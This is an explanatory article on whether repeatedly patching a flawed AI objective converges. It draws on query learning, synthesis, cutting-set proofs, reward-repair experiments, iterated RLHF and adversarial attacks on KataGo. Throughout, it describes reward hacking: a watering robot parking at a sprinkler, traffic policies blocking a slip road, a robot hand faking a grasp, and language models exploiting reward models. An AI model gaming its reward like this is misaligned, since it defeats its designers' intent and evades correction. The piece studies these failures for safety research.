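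Another of Angluin's results shows that correcting a system with specific examples can take exponentially fewer queries than only telling it whether it is right. For example, a rule might accept a plan if it has all the features on at least one of 21 lists, with 40 possible features in total. If the designer answers each wrong proposal for the rule with a specific plan that the proposal misjudges, and also answers questions about individual plans, the system can always find the rule with at most 22 proposals and 840 questions. If the designer still answers questions about individual plans but replies to proposals with only "yes" or "no", some rules of this kind take at least 1,048,575 queries to find.

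Letting the system ask more kinds of question doesn't always help. Angluin describes the "double sunflower", a construction devised in a seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It has N candidates, and an uncooperative teacher can truthfully answer six kinds of query while eliminating at most one candidate each time, so the system needs N − 1 queries. Like the lock example, this result assumes that the system can propose only sets from the original list.

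The designer in these proofs can also check a proposed objective completely, which few real designers can do. Angluin suggests random tests as a practical substitute. If an objective is wrong about at least 1% of cases, 299 random cases have about a 95% chance of exposing an error. An objective that passes enough tests is therefore probably right about most cases. But an optimizer does not choose strategies at random. In the 20-choice example, an objective that is right about 99% of the plans can still be wrong about 10,000 of them, and the optimizer will choose one of those if it scores highest.

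### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis is a way to write computer programs using a loop much like patching. A synthesizer proposes a program, and a verifier searches for a case in which the program violates a formal specification. The synthesizer then proposes a program that handles this case and all the earlier ones correctly, and the loop repeats. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) analyses when such loops find a correct program.

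If the number of candidate programs is finite and every reply from the verifier eliminates at least one, the loop must end with a correct program. This is the same argument as for the cleaning robot, with programs in place of strategies. The loop can still be slow. Jha and Seshia prove that solving the problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

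They also give a lower bound on the number of examples the loop needs. The bound is the "teaching dimension", the number of examples a helpful teacher who knows the answer must show to single out the hardest target in a class. It can be as high as the number of candidates minus one. For instance, suppose either all 1,048,576 plans are acceptable or exactly one is not. To prove from examples alone that all are acceptable, the teacher has to show every plan.

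A system that starts by assuming that all the plans are acceptable would need at most one correction. The bound doesn't apply to this system because it relies on a verifier that is certain to flag any error, not just on examples. Without such a verifier, a designer can reach the right specification almost immediately but still have to check a million plans to confirm that it is right.

When the number of candidate programs is infinite, nothing guarantees that the loop ends. Jha and Seshia ask instead whether the synthesizer eventually settles on the right program, which can happen without the synthesizer detecting it. This depends on which counterexamples the verifier can find. Always supplying the smallest counterexample doesn't change what the synthesizer can eventually learn, because it can find the smallest one from any other by making further queries. They conclude that a verifier that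 finds only counterexamples below a fixed size is strictly less powerful, because it can't distinguish two programs whose faults all lie above the limit.

A third kind of verifier looks only for faults smaller than the largest correct example so far, much as engineers sometimes simulate a system for only as long as its known correct runs. Jha and Seshia describe a finite family of rules for which this verifier never finds a fault. Each rule permits all the numbers up to some limit, so every fault is larger than every correct example. Similarly, someone who tests a robot only below speeds already known to be safe would never catch it going too fast. More examples of correct behaviour might still reveal the limit, but this verifier cannot.

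Even an unrestricted verifier has the advantage of a formal statement of what the program should do. Someone patching an AI system's goal specification usually has no such statement and must recognize failures by judgment. The proofs therefore show what patching can achieve when the observing step works unusually well.

### Patching rules that people exploit

*Incremental Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) applies repeated patching to auctions and elections. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's stated preferences into an outcome, and people can sometimes manipulate it by lying about what they want. Economists usually try to design a mechanism in which lying never benefits the liar. Conitzer and Sandholm instead start with a naive mechanism, find ways to manipulate it, change the outcomes so that those lies no longer help, and repeat.

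Sometimes one round of patching is enough. In an auction where the highest bidder pays their own bid, someone who values a painting at £10,000 does better to bid just above the next-highest bid of, say, £7,000. The patch charges this bidder £7,000 for an honest bid of £10,000, which gives them the same advantage for telling the truth. Applying the patch to every possible set of bids at once produces the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard design in which bidders never gain by lying.

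In other cases, one patch undoes another. Suppose a seller has a single customer, who values an item at £1, £2 or £3. The seller charges whatever the customer claims the item is worth. A customer who values it at £3 can claim £2, so the seller lowers the price for a claim of £3 to £2. A customer who values it at £2 can claim £1, so the seller lowers the price for a claim of £2 to £1. Now a customer who values it at £3 has a reason to claim £2 again, so the seller lowers the price for a claim of £3 to £1. Every claim then leads to a price of £1, and the seller has lost revenue. This loop ends even though patches reopen old loopholes, because the prices only fall and they can't fall forever. The fifth condition of the termination proof is therefore stricter than necessary, as long as something else makes irreversible progress.

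Elections are harder, because no desirable voting rule is completely immune to manipulation. Suppose four voters rank Brown first, three rank Adams first, and two rank Clark first but prefer Adams to Brown. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Brown wins. One of Clark's supporters could vote for Adams instead and create a tie, which Adams wins if the rules break ties in his favour. The patch therefore makes Adams the winner for the original votes. If Brown's lead were larger, the outcome would take more rounds of patching to change. When Conitzer and Sandholm apply the procedure to all possible votes, it leads to a familiar rule in which the top two candidates go to a runoff.

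Voters can still manipulate a runoff, so this loop never eliminates manipulation. But Conitzer and Sandholm argue that the manipulations left after many rounds may be too hard for people to find. For one version of their method, which makes some changes at random, they prove that even detecting whether a profitable lie exists is computationally intractable in the worst case. Their more general argument assumes that the participants have less computing power than the designer, and it gives no protection against an optimizer that can search further than the designer did.

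## Proofs and models for continuous and growing sets of strategies

The proof for finite sets works by counting strategies, which is impossible if strategies vary continuously. A robot that can drive at any speed up to 1 m/s has infinitely many speeds to choose from, so an owner who bans them one at a time will never finish. Patching can still converge if each patch removes a bad strategy along with all strategies close to it.

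### A loop with infinitely many strategies

Suppose a robot throws a ball straight up for a dog, at any speed up to 10 m/s, and its proxy rewards faster throws. The owner wants the ball never to rise above the top of the garden fence, which is 1.25 m above the robot's hand. This sets infinitely many requirements, one for each moment of the flight. If gravity is 10 m/s², a ball thrown at v m/s is vt − 5t² metres above the hand after t seconds.

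The owner watches a throw, finds the moment when the ball is highest above the fence, and adds a rule for only that moment, instead of writing down all these requirements.

| Round | Throwing speed | Highest point | Rule the owner adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m/s | 5.00 m | No higher than the fence after 1 second |
| 2 | 6.25 m/s | 1.95 m | No higher than the fence after 0.625 seconds |
| 3 | 5.125 m/s | 1.31 m | No higher than the fence after 0.5125 seconds |
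| 4 | 5.0015 m/s | 1.2508 m | None |

The robot responds to the first rule with a nearest unblocked strategy. It still throws the ball over the fence, but at a speed that brings it back down level with the fence after exactly one second. The rule has still excluded every speed above 6.25 m/s. After three rules, the ball rises less than a millimetre too high. An owner who can tolerate a millimetre can stop adding rules at that point. Eliminating the error entirely would take infinitely many rules, because each new rule still permits a throw that is slightly too fast.

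This is a simple case of a cutting-set method. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, describe the general procedure, which is closely related to an algorithm that Blankenship and Falk published in 1976:

1. Find the highest-scoring plan that meets every requirement listed so far.
2. Find the true requirement that this plan violates most.
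3. Stop if the violation is small enough. Otherwise add that requirement to the list and repeat.

Engineers use such methods for designs that have to work under a range of conditions. In one of Mutapcic and Boyd's examples, a computer chooses settings for 40 antennas so that they pick up a signal from one direction and reject signals from others. If the antennas are exactly where planned, the best settings reduce unwanted signals to about 0.3% of the wanted one, but small displacements ruin this performance. In each round, the cutting-set method adds the most damaging displacements to the list of requirements. The final settings keep unwanted signals to about 21% of the wanted one even under the worst displacements.

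*Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) gives a general guarantee for the Blankenship and Falk algorithm.

According to that paper, the loop either stops at the best acceptable plan or produces a series of plans. If that series settles on a plan, it is a best acceptable plan. The guarantee does not limit the number of rounds.

### How many rounds the loop can take

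Mutapcic and Boyd derive a limit by adding the assumption that similar plans have similar faults. Each plan is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and all plans lie within a distance R of a central point. The assumption is then that moving a plan by a distance d changes its violation of any requirement by at most L × d, where L is a constant. The designer stops when no violation is greater than e.

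Of any two plans that the designer rejected, the earlier one violated some requirement by more than e, and the designer then added that requirement to the list. The later plan satisfies it because the optimizer must obey the whole list. The violation therefore differs by more than e between the two plans, so they lie more than e/L apart.

A limited space has room for only so many points that far apart. Draw a ball of radius e/(2L) around each rejected plan. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius R + e/(2L). The volume of an n-dimensional ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so K rejected plans must satisfy

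K × (e/2L)ⁿ ≤ (R + e/2L)ⁿ

which gives

K ≤ (1 + 2RL/e)ⁿ

Mutapcic and Boyd print a smaller limit, (1 + RL/e)ⁿ, because they use the diameter of the small balls where the formula needs the radius. With R = 1, L = 1 and e = 0.2, the printed limit in one dimension is six rejected plans, but ten points with gaps of 0.22 fit between −1 and 1.

Having infinitely many strategies therefore doesn't prevent convergence, but the limit grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. If RL/e is 10:

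| Numbers that describe a plan (n) | Most plans the designer can reject |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 441 |
| 5 | about 4.1 million |
| 10 | about 1.7 × 10¹³ |

At one round per second, the last figure comes to more than 500,000 years.

The assumption about similar plans is essential. Suppose a robot can move at night at 1 m/s, 1/2 m/s, 1/3 m/s and so on, or stay still, and its proxy rewards speed. Any movement wakes the baby. If the owner bans one speed at a time, starting with the fastest, she never finishes, even though all the speeds lie between 0 and 1. The harm doesn't shrink as the robot slows down, so no value of L is large enough. A rule against moving at night would have solved the problem in one round.

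### Why the loop often ends much sooner

The limit describes the worst case, and actual loops can end much sooner. For the ball-throwing robot, R is 5 m/s, L is 2 seconds (the longest time the ball can be in the air) and e is 1 millimetre. These values give a limit of 20,001 rejected throws, but the owner rejected only three.

The antenna problem took 20 rounds. Its plans consist of 80 numbers, so the limit would exceed 10¹⁰⁵ even if RL/e were only 10. Each round could add up to 322 requirements, so the loop may have used several thousand patches, still a tiny fraction of the limit. *Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions* (2015) cites a study that needed about four rounds on average, even for plans covering 150 time periods, although the paper's own examples often took more. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), such methods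 often get close to the best solution in very few rounds, which is partly why they are popular.

How well repeated patching works depends largely on how many plans each requirement excludes. In the worst case, each requirement excludes only a small region around one bad plan, and the designer has to find every region separately. In many engineering problems, a requirement excludes everything on one side of a boundary, as the owner's rules did with fast throws. The loopholes in an AI system's goal specification may not be arranged so that one requirement can exclude many of them.

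The number of patches needed also depends on which violated requirement is added each time. *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) discusses a problem with a single number to choose, between 0 and 6. Higher numbers score better, but nothing above 2 is acceptable. The requirement that each chosen number violates most excludes little besides that number and those above it, so a loop that always adds the most violated requirement needs 27 patches to get from 6 to 2. One of the less violated requirements would have excluded everything above 2 at once. A designer who always fixes the worst violation can therefore miss a much better patch. Turan and colleagues instead look for the requirement that most reduces the best remaining score. Finding it can be as hard as solving the whole problem, but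 in their tests an approximate search was almost always good enough.

### Choosing which plans to test

The loop can also be slow because of the plans it tests. Drori and Teboulle (2014), in *An optimal variant of Kelley's cutting-plane method*, explain this for Kelley's older method, which models a function from the points it has tested and always tests next the point that looks best in the model. Regions without nearby tests can look better than they are, so the method keeps jumping to places where the model is least accurate. An optimizer that maximizes a patched proxy similarly tends to end up where the designer has not yet looked.

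One remedy is to keep each new plan close to earlier ones, which Mutapcic and Boyd say can greatly reduce the number of rounds. Drori and Teboulle's own method guarantees an error of at most RL/√N after N tests. To reach an error of e when RL/e is 10, it needs 100 tests, regardless of the number of dimensions. Another remedy is to test plans near the middle of the remaining region, so that each patch removes a large share of it, much as the halving algorithm discards half of the candidate objectives. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of tests as about n log(1/e), where n is the number of dimensions and e is now the relative error. With ten dimensions and a relative error of one part in ten, that is a few dozen tests instead of 17 trillion.

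These guarantees apply to convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Many everyday problems aren't convex. For example, a robot can pass a vase on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes goes through the vase. The methods also let the designer choose which plans to test, whereas in an ordinary patching loop the optimizer's output determines them.

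### Every plan before the last is unacceptable

Even when a cutting-set loop converges quickly, every plan it produces except the last violates a true requirement. The designer's list contains only some of the requirements, so the optimizer can choose any acceptable plan and some unacceptable ones. It picks whichever scores highest. If that plan meets all the true requirements, it is the best acceptable plan and the loop ends. Otherwise, the designer adds another requirement.

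The loop therefore approaches the acceptable plans from outside. *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles* (Oustry and Cerulli, 2023) points out that such a loop may satisfy all the requirements only in the limit. This is harmless if the rejected plans exist only on a computer, as most of the antenna settings do. If a robot has to carry out each plan before anyone can judge it, every round involves a real failure that the designer has to survive.

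For convex problems, Mutapcic and Boyd show how to get an acceptable plan early by blending a rejected plan with a known safe one. Suppose the owner of the ball-throwing robot knows that a throw at 3 m/s peaks 0.80 m below the top of the fence. The second throw, at 6.25 m/s, peaked 0.70 m above it. Weighting the safe speed by 0.70/(0.70 + 0.80), or about 47%, and the rejected speed by the other 53% gives 4.73 m/s. That throw peaks at 1.12 m, which is below the top of the fence. The method works only if the designer already has a safe plan and can measure how badly the rejected plan fails.

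### What a real designer may lack

The proof assumes a checker that finds the worst violation in every plan. This assumption is demanding because, as Turan and colleagues note, confirming that even one plan is acceptable requires searching through all the requirements. A checker that underestimates the violations can stop the loop too early. Mutapcic and Boyd write that with an approximate checker, one cannot be certain whether a given plan is acceptable.

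A checker doesn't have to be perfect, though. Oustry and Cerulli study one that may miss the worst violation but always finds one at least 1 − δ times as large. For linear requirements and a suitably curved objective, they prove that the gap between the current plan's score and that of the best acceptable plan is at most proportional to

1 / ((1 − δ)² (k + 2))

after k rounds. If the checker always finds a violation at least half as large as the worst, the same guarantee takes about four times as many rounds as with a perfect checker. If it finds one only a tenth as large, the guarantee takes about 100 times as many. But a checker that cannot detect some kind of violation at all, like the evaluators who watched a robot hand pretend to grasp an object, gets no guarantee from this result.

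Oustry and Cerulli also show that, in their setting, the loop needs to keep only two rules at a time: the newest one and a weighted average of the earlier ones. By contrast, the cleaning robot that remembered only one rule could alternate between two loopholes forever.

The proof also assumes that each patch states something the designer requires. Such a patch never excludes an acceptable plan, and it excludes every plan within a distance e/L of the rejected one. A patch that only describes the observed behaviour may exclude far fewer plans. If the owner bans throws between 9.99 and 10 m/s, the robot throws at just under 9.99 m/s. With bans this narrow, she needs about 500 to bring the speed down to 5 m/s, instead of the three rules that refer to the fence.

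This assumption is the main difference between the cutting-set proofs and Arbital's argument, in which designers cannot state exactly what they want. In a cutting-set method, they can state it, but only one piece at a time. The method therefore helps someone who knows all the relevant standards but cannot apply them all at once. It is much less useful to someone who can see that a plan is bad but cannot say what general requirement it violates.

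Finally, the number of dimensions has to stay fixed. If the robot learns to choose the angle of its throw as well as the speed, two numbers describe each plan instead of one. When RL/e is 10, each additional number multiplies the limit by 21. Earlier rules may also have to change, since a rule about height doesn't stop a ball from going sideways through a window.

### When new loopholes keep arriving

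If the strategy space keeps growing, the outcome depends on whether the designer patches loopholes faster than new ones appear. In a simple model with invented numbers, a specification starts with 100 loopholes. Each round, the system's growing abilities open 4 more and the designer patches 10. The total falls by 6 per round, so 4 are left after 16 rounds, and the designer clears the backlog in round 17.

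If there are *N* loopholes at the start, *a* new ones appear per round and the designer patches *p* per round, clearing the backlog takes about *N*/(*p* − *a*) rounds, provided that *p* is greater than *a*. If the designer patches 10 per round but 12 new ones appear instead of 4, the total rises by 2 per round and the designer never clears the backlog. Even when only 4 appear per round and the backlog has been cleared, the designer has to keep patching 4 per round to prevent a new backlog for as long as the system keeps gaining abilities.

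The model assumes that the designer can find 10 loopholes in every round, no matter how few remain. In practice, loopholes may become harder to find as they become rarer. If the designer instead finds 10% of the existing loopholes in each round, the total levels off at 36 with 4 new ones per round, rather than reaching zero, and at 108 with 12 new ones per round, rather than rising forever. Faster growth in the system's abilities then leaves more loopholes open at any time, but even slow growth leaves some.

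### When patches create loopholes

Another model, also purely illustrative, concerns patches that create new loopholes, like the reward for not touching a flowerpot. Suppose a specification starts with 50 loopholes and each patch creates 0.8 new ones on average. The first 50 patches create 40 loopholes, the patches for those create 32, and so on. The expected total is

50 + 40 + 32 + … = 50 / (1 − 0.8) = 250 patches

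The number of patches the designer needs is very sensitive to how many new loopholes each patch creates. If a patch creates 0.5 new loopholes on average, the expected number of patches is 100. It rises to 500 at an average of 0.9 and 5,000 at 0.99, and it is infinite at one or more.

The loop can end with probability 1 even when the average number of patches it needs is infinite. This happens if each patch is equally likely to create no loopholes or two, which is one on average, because occasional runs are long enough to make the average length infinite. If the chance of creating two rises to 60%, each patch creates 1.2 loopholes on average, and a loop that starts with 50 loopholes has less than a two-in-a-billion chance of ever ending.

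The model also assumes that new loopholes can appear without limit. A designer has to keep the average below one unless some progress is irreversible, as with permanent bans in a finite strategy space or the falling prices in Conitzer and Sandholm's example.

A designer can also fail when the two problems occur together, even if either alone would be manageable. Suppose the designer patches 10 loopholes per round, each patch creates 0.8 new ones on average, and the system's growing abilities add another 4 each round. The patches remove a net 2 loopholes, so the total rises by 2 per round. Counting patches would not reveal this, because the designer closes 10 per round whether the total is rising or falling.

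## Experiments that run the patching loop for several rounds

Experimenters can check whether a patching loop is making progress by running a separate test, one the patches don't affect, as the loop proceeds. Research teams have done this with simulated control tasks, small language models and programs that play Go.

### Repairing a reward through comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates patching for a designer who has written a flawed reward function. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's function and adds a correction:

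repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

The correction is a neural network that gives a number, positive or negative, for each step the system might take. The method also needs a reference policy, which is some existing way of doing the task. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. Pair every run of one policy with every run of the other, and ask a judge which run in each pair is better.
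4. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far, and return to step 1.

Many corrections would usually fit the same comparisons. If the judge prefers run B but the reward ranks run A higher, the method could lower the reward for A or raise the reward for B, and it favours lowering the reward for A. Where the reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method favours leaving the rewards for both runs unchanged.

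For example, suppose a robot makes breakfast, and its proxy gives 10 points for cake, 8 for porridge, 6 for eggs and 4 for toast. The reference policy always makes toast. The robot makes cake, its owner says she would rather have had toast, and the method lowers the score for cake to below 4. The robot then makes porridge. If porridge is her favourite, one correction was enough, and would have been even if the menu had included a hundred other dishes with low scores. With the longer menu, a method that compared dishes at random would need about 50 comparisons, on average, before one involved the cake.

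Raising the score for toast to 11 would have fitted the owner's answer equally well. The robot would then have made toast every day and never tried porridge.

### Results on four simulated tasks

The researchers tested the method on four tasks with proxies known to cause reward hacking:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Behaviour it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Set lockdown rules in a pandemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected |
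| Give insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Control cars joining a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road |
| Water tomatoes on a small grid | Counts tomatoes as watered if the robot stands at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

The judge was a program with access to the true reward. It usually chose the better run, but it made random mistakes, especially when two runs were about equally good. It made 361 comparisons per round for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic.

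After two corrections, the method outperformed every alternative on three tasks and tied with a method that learns a reward from scratch on the fourth, the traffic task. By the last round, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and its policies were better than the reference policies. When the researchers later ran each method nine times per task, its advantage over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on each task except traffic.

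The alternatives failed on the tomato task. The method that learned a reward from scratch was trained on many comparisons in which the better run visited more tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, it rewarded the robot for being on any square with a tomato, so the robot went to one tomato and stayed there. Adding comparisons improved the method's performance in some rounds and worsened it in others.

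Another method corrected the proxy but compared the current policy's runs only with each other. Because all of these runs headed for the sprinkler, the comparisons provided information only about the tomatoes along the way. The method raised the reward for those tomatoes, which strengthened the robot's incentive to keep heading for the sprinkler.

The researchers also ran their method without its preference for lowering rewards. This version raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, as in the toast example, and the robot watered few tomatoes besides the three that the reference policy watered.

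Surprisingly, replacing the reference policy with a random one made little difference to the results. But replacing the proxy with a random reward function kept the method from getting close to the best possible performance on the tomato task. Repair therefore depends on the designer having already put useful information into the proxy. It also depends on a reasonably reliable judge. A slight increase in the judge's random mistakes had no effect on the tomato task, but halving its sensitivity to differences in quality reduced performance.

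### What the proofs guarantee

The study includes two kinds of guarantee, and neither amounts to a proof that the tested loop converges on the right objective.

One guarantee limits the total "regret" of a variant of the method. In each round, regret is the gap between the true value of the best possible policy and the average true value of the two policies that the judge compares. After T rounds, leaving aside some slowly growing factors,

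total regret ≤ c × √T

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by T limits the average regret per round to c/√T. The limit after 10,000 rounds is therefore a tenth of the limit after 100. The average approaches zero, but the bound doesn't identify a round at which the designer can safely stop.

The proof assumes that the true value of a run is a weighted sum of known features. In the pandemic task, these might be the number of deaths, the number of days in lockdown and the cost to businesses. The designer needs to know the features but not their weights. If political damage is left out and the other features can't stand in for it, no choice of weights can make up for the omission. Under this assumption, the limit on regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, much more slowly than the limit for cutting-set loops, which grows exponentially.

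The guarantee also requires the method to sometimes compare the two policies whose difference is most uncertain, among those that might still be the best. Finding this pair is intractable when the reward is a complex neural network, so the version used on the four tasks always compares the current policy with the reference policy instead. The guarantee can't cover this version, because a mediocre reference policy would add the same amount of regret in every round, and the total would grow in proportion to T instead of √T.

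The researchers tested the variant with the guarantee on three small random problems, each with 729 possible policies. In runs of 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T towards the end. To get this result, they had to use a smaller margin for uncertainty than the proof requires, because the larger margin would not rule out any policies in a feasible number of rounds.

The other guarantee applies to the tested way of choosing comparisons. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The judge has already compared this policy's runs with the reference policy's runs, and the repaired reward agrees with every verdict. Because the policy is the best one under the repaired reward, that reward never ranks its runs below the reference policy's, so the judge doesn't either.

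This theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, or that the final policy is the best one. Suppose the breakfast robot has settled on porridge, but its owner would like eggs even more. The repaired reward already predicts that she prefers porridge to toast, so the method has nothing to correct. Because the robot never makes eggs, she never gets to say that she prefers them.

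The theorem also assumes a judge that makes no mistakes, a comparison of every run that either policy could produce, and training that always finds the best policy. The experiments only approximated these conditions. When the reference policy is random, "at least as good as the reference policy" is a very low standard, although the policies in the experiments far exceeded it.

### Training for longer on a repaired reward

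In every round, the researchers trained the policy for a fixed number of steps. They later trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer. On the traffic and pandemic tasks, the new policies did as well as before or better. On the insulin task, they did well at first, but longer training eventually made them worse by the true measure.

The repaired insulin reward was therefore good enough for the amount of optimization used during the repair, but not for substantially more. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that larger networks exploited a traffic reward that looked harmless with smaller ones. The average score alone doesn't show whether the longer-trained insulin policies found a particular loophole or deteriorated in some other way. Either way, a designer who stopped when the policy looked good would have been wrong to assume the reward was safe to optimize freely.

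The researchers recommend training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it limits how hard anyone should optimize the reward. A designer who wants to use a stronger optimizer has to restart the loop with it.

### Repeated rounds of feedback for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

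If this last step goes too far, the language model over-optimizes, meaning the reward model's scores keep rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. Many developers respond with iterated RLHF, in which they collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and train the language model again. The new comparisons can correct the scores of answers that exploited the old reward model.

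Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with several variations. The language model had only 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each round, a separate model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers repeated nearly every variation eight times and checked the results on 2,000 instructions not used for training.

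They compared three ways of handling the comparisons:

- Train each new reward model on only the latest round's comparisons.
- Pool the comparisons from every round so far.
- Take a sample from every round, keeping the total the same size as one round.

In the first round, the language model's performance collapsed when training moved it far from its starting point. The reward model still gave it high scores, but its average score from the judge fell below zero. By the fourth round, all three ways of handling the data prevented this collapse. Pooling worked best, especially at intermediate distances from the starting point, and was already ahead by the second round.

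Pooling might help by preserving old corrections or by providing more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had learned from four times as many comparisons as the other reward models. Sampling from every round also preserves some old corrections, but it worked only slightly better than using the latest round alone. This suggests most of pooling's advantage comes from the amount of data. Wolf and colleagues point out that earlier research also found less over-optimization with more training data.

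The reward models trained only on the latest comparisons improved over the four rounds instead of cycling endlessly like the cleaning robot that had room for only one rule. Each new reward model learns about many kinds of answer at once, so discarding old comparisons need not reopen every old loophole. Four rounds may also be too few for a slow cycle to appear.

### A plateau with some over-optimization left

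The improvement became small after about three rounds. The reward model's scores moved closer to the judge's each round, but a gap remained, and every variation still showed some over-optimization after four rounds. When the researchers compared the whole range of scores instead of just the averages, they found that the reward model and the judge diverged again as the language model moved further from its starting point.

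A plateau could mean that the loop has found nearly all the errors it can, or that the reward model is too small to represent the judge's preferences any better. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since reward models with 160 million parameters did consistently better than those with 70 million. The gain was greatest for methods that combined the reward models from several rounds, for instance by using the lowest of their scores. Additional rounds and a larger reward model may therefore fix different errors.

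The starting point for each round also mattered. In the most reliable variation, every round of training restarted from the original language model. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it over-optimized again in the second round. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had received new corrections.

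Correcting a reward therefore doesn't necessarily correct a system that has already learned to exploit it. The proof for finite sets assumes that the optimizer moves to the next-best strategy after each ban. A trained model may be unable to do this, because long training makes its answers less varied, leaving fewer alternatives to try. Starting again avoids the problem but discards useful skills the model gained in earlier rounds. Starting each round partway between the old and new models produced steady improvement, but it could not rescue the runs with the worst over-optimization.

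Wolf and colleagues also explain why theory doesn't guarantee that this loop converges. Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved a theorem about models that change the data they are later retrained on. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining approaches a single stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data it produces.

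Reinforcement learning often violates this condition. Suppose a reward model gives long answers 7.1 points and short ones 7.0. Lowering the score for long answers by 0.2 could make the language model switch almost entirely to short answers. The next round of comparisons would then be about short answers, and the reward model could change again. The loop may still settle, as these four rounds partly did, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

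### Patching a Go program

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied patches to KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. The patches correct weaknesses in KataGo's play, not errors in its goal, which was always to win, but the loop is similar. A second program, the adversary, acts as the optimizer and is trained to find strategies that beat KataGo. KataGo's developers then train it to resist those strategies. A reward model is also a neural network that has to withstand a search for its mistakes, so the experiment bears on how well such networks learn from patches.

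In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues published an attack on KataGo. Their adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then captures the whole ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as human players readily do, but it doesn't detect the threat.

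From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its training games from positions of this kind. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. Researchers then trained new adversaries, which used variations of the same attack:

| Version of KataGo | Time spent on patching | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
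| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% |

In all these games, KataGo could take 4,096 search steps per move to look ahead. The results show that 17 months of patching had not made the ring attack unreliable. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't prove that KataGo was becoming weaker, because the adversaries received different amounts and kinds of training.

The researchers found another weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo would give away two stones expecting to take one back, but the rules forbade the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. An adversary that used this trick won 91% of its games when KataGo took 512 search steps per move, well above the 64 it needs for superhuman play. Training this adversary took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

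In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two-stone attack and the latest ring attack to the training games. By May, the two-stone attack won none of 200 games at 512 steps, and the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 steps. But the researchers then trained the adversary in the last row of the table, which won 75% of its games, and 56% even when KataGo took 65,536 steps per move.

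### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer was patching the program by hand while trying to preserve its general strength. Tseng and colleagues automated the loop to see if a more systematic effort would work. They started with the June 2022 version of KataGo as the defender and the original adversary as its opponent. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, with about 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved defender.

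After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. However, the ninth adversary, which it had not yet trained against, won 59% of the time at 4,096 search steps and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries used forms of the ring attack, differing mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it.

The researchers also trained two new adversaries that had never faced the earlier defenders, and both still relied on rings. One, with less than 5% as much training as the final defender, won 81% of its games when that defender took 512 steps per move. The other won 91% at 512 steps.

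Unlike the ninth adversary, these two did badly when the defender searched for more steps. The one that won 81% of its games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 72% against unpatched KataGo even at 10 million steps. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection, especially when the defender ran a long search.

This protection made the final defender weaker against the unpatched version it had started from. When both took 4,096 steps per move, the unpatched version won 66% of the games. This resembles the loss of acceptable plans under an overly broad ban, except that nobody chose what the defender would lose.

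Some rounds also gave a false impression of success. The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat. Someone who stopped after one of these rounds might have concluded that the loopholes were nearly gone. But the ninth adversary could beat those defenders. The researchers conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training and that the defenders were no more secure than the last defender.

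### Why nine rounds did not remove one kind of attack

A person can describe the ring attack in a sentence and teach a beginner to resist it, so "watch out for rings" is an obvious class patch. The defender saw thousands of examples, but seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule, even though the differences between the attacks are minor to a human player.

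The Go experiments are evidence against relying on neural networks to learn the general rule behind their patches just because that rule is simpler. One commenter on Stuart Armstrong's essay thought they might, but a rule that is simple for a person may not be simple for a network that represents the board differently.

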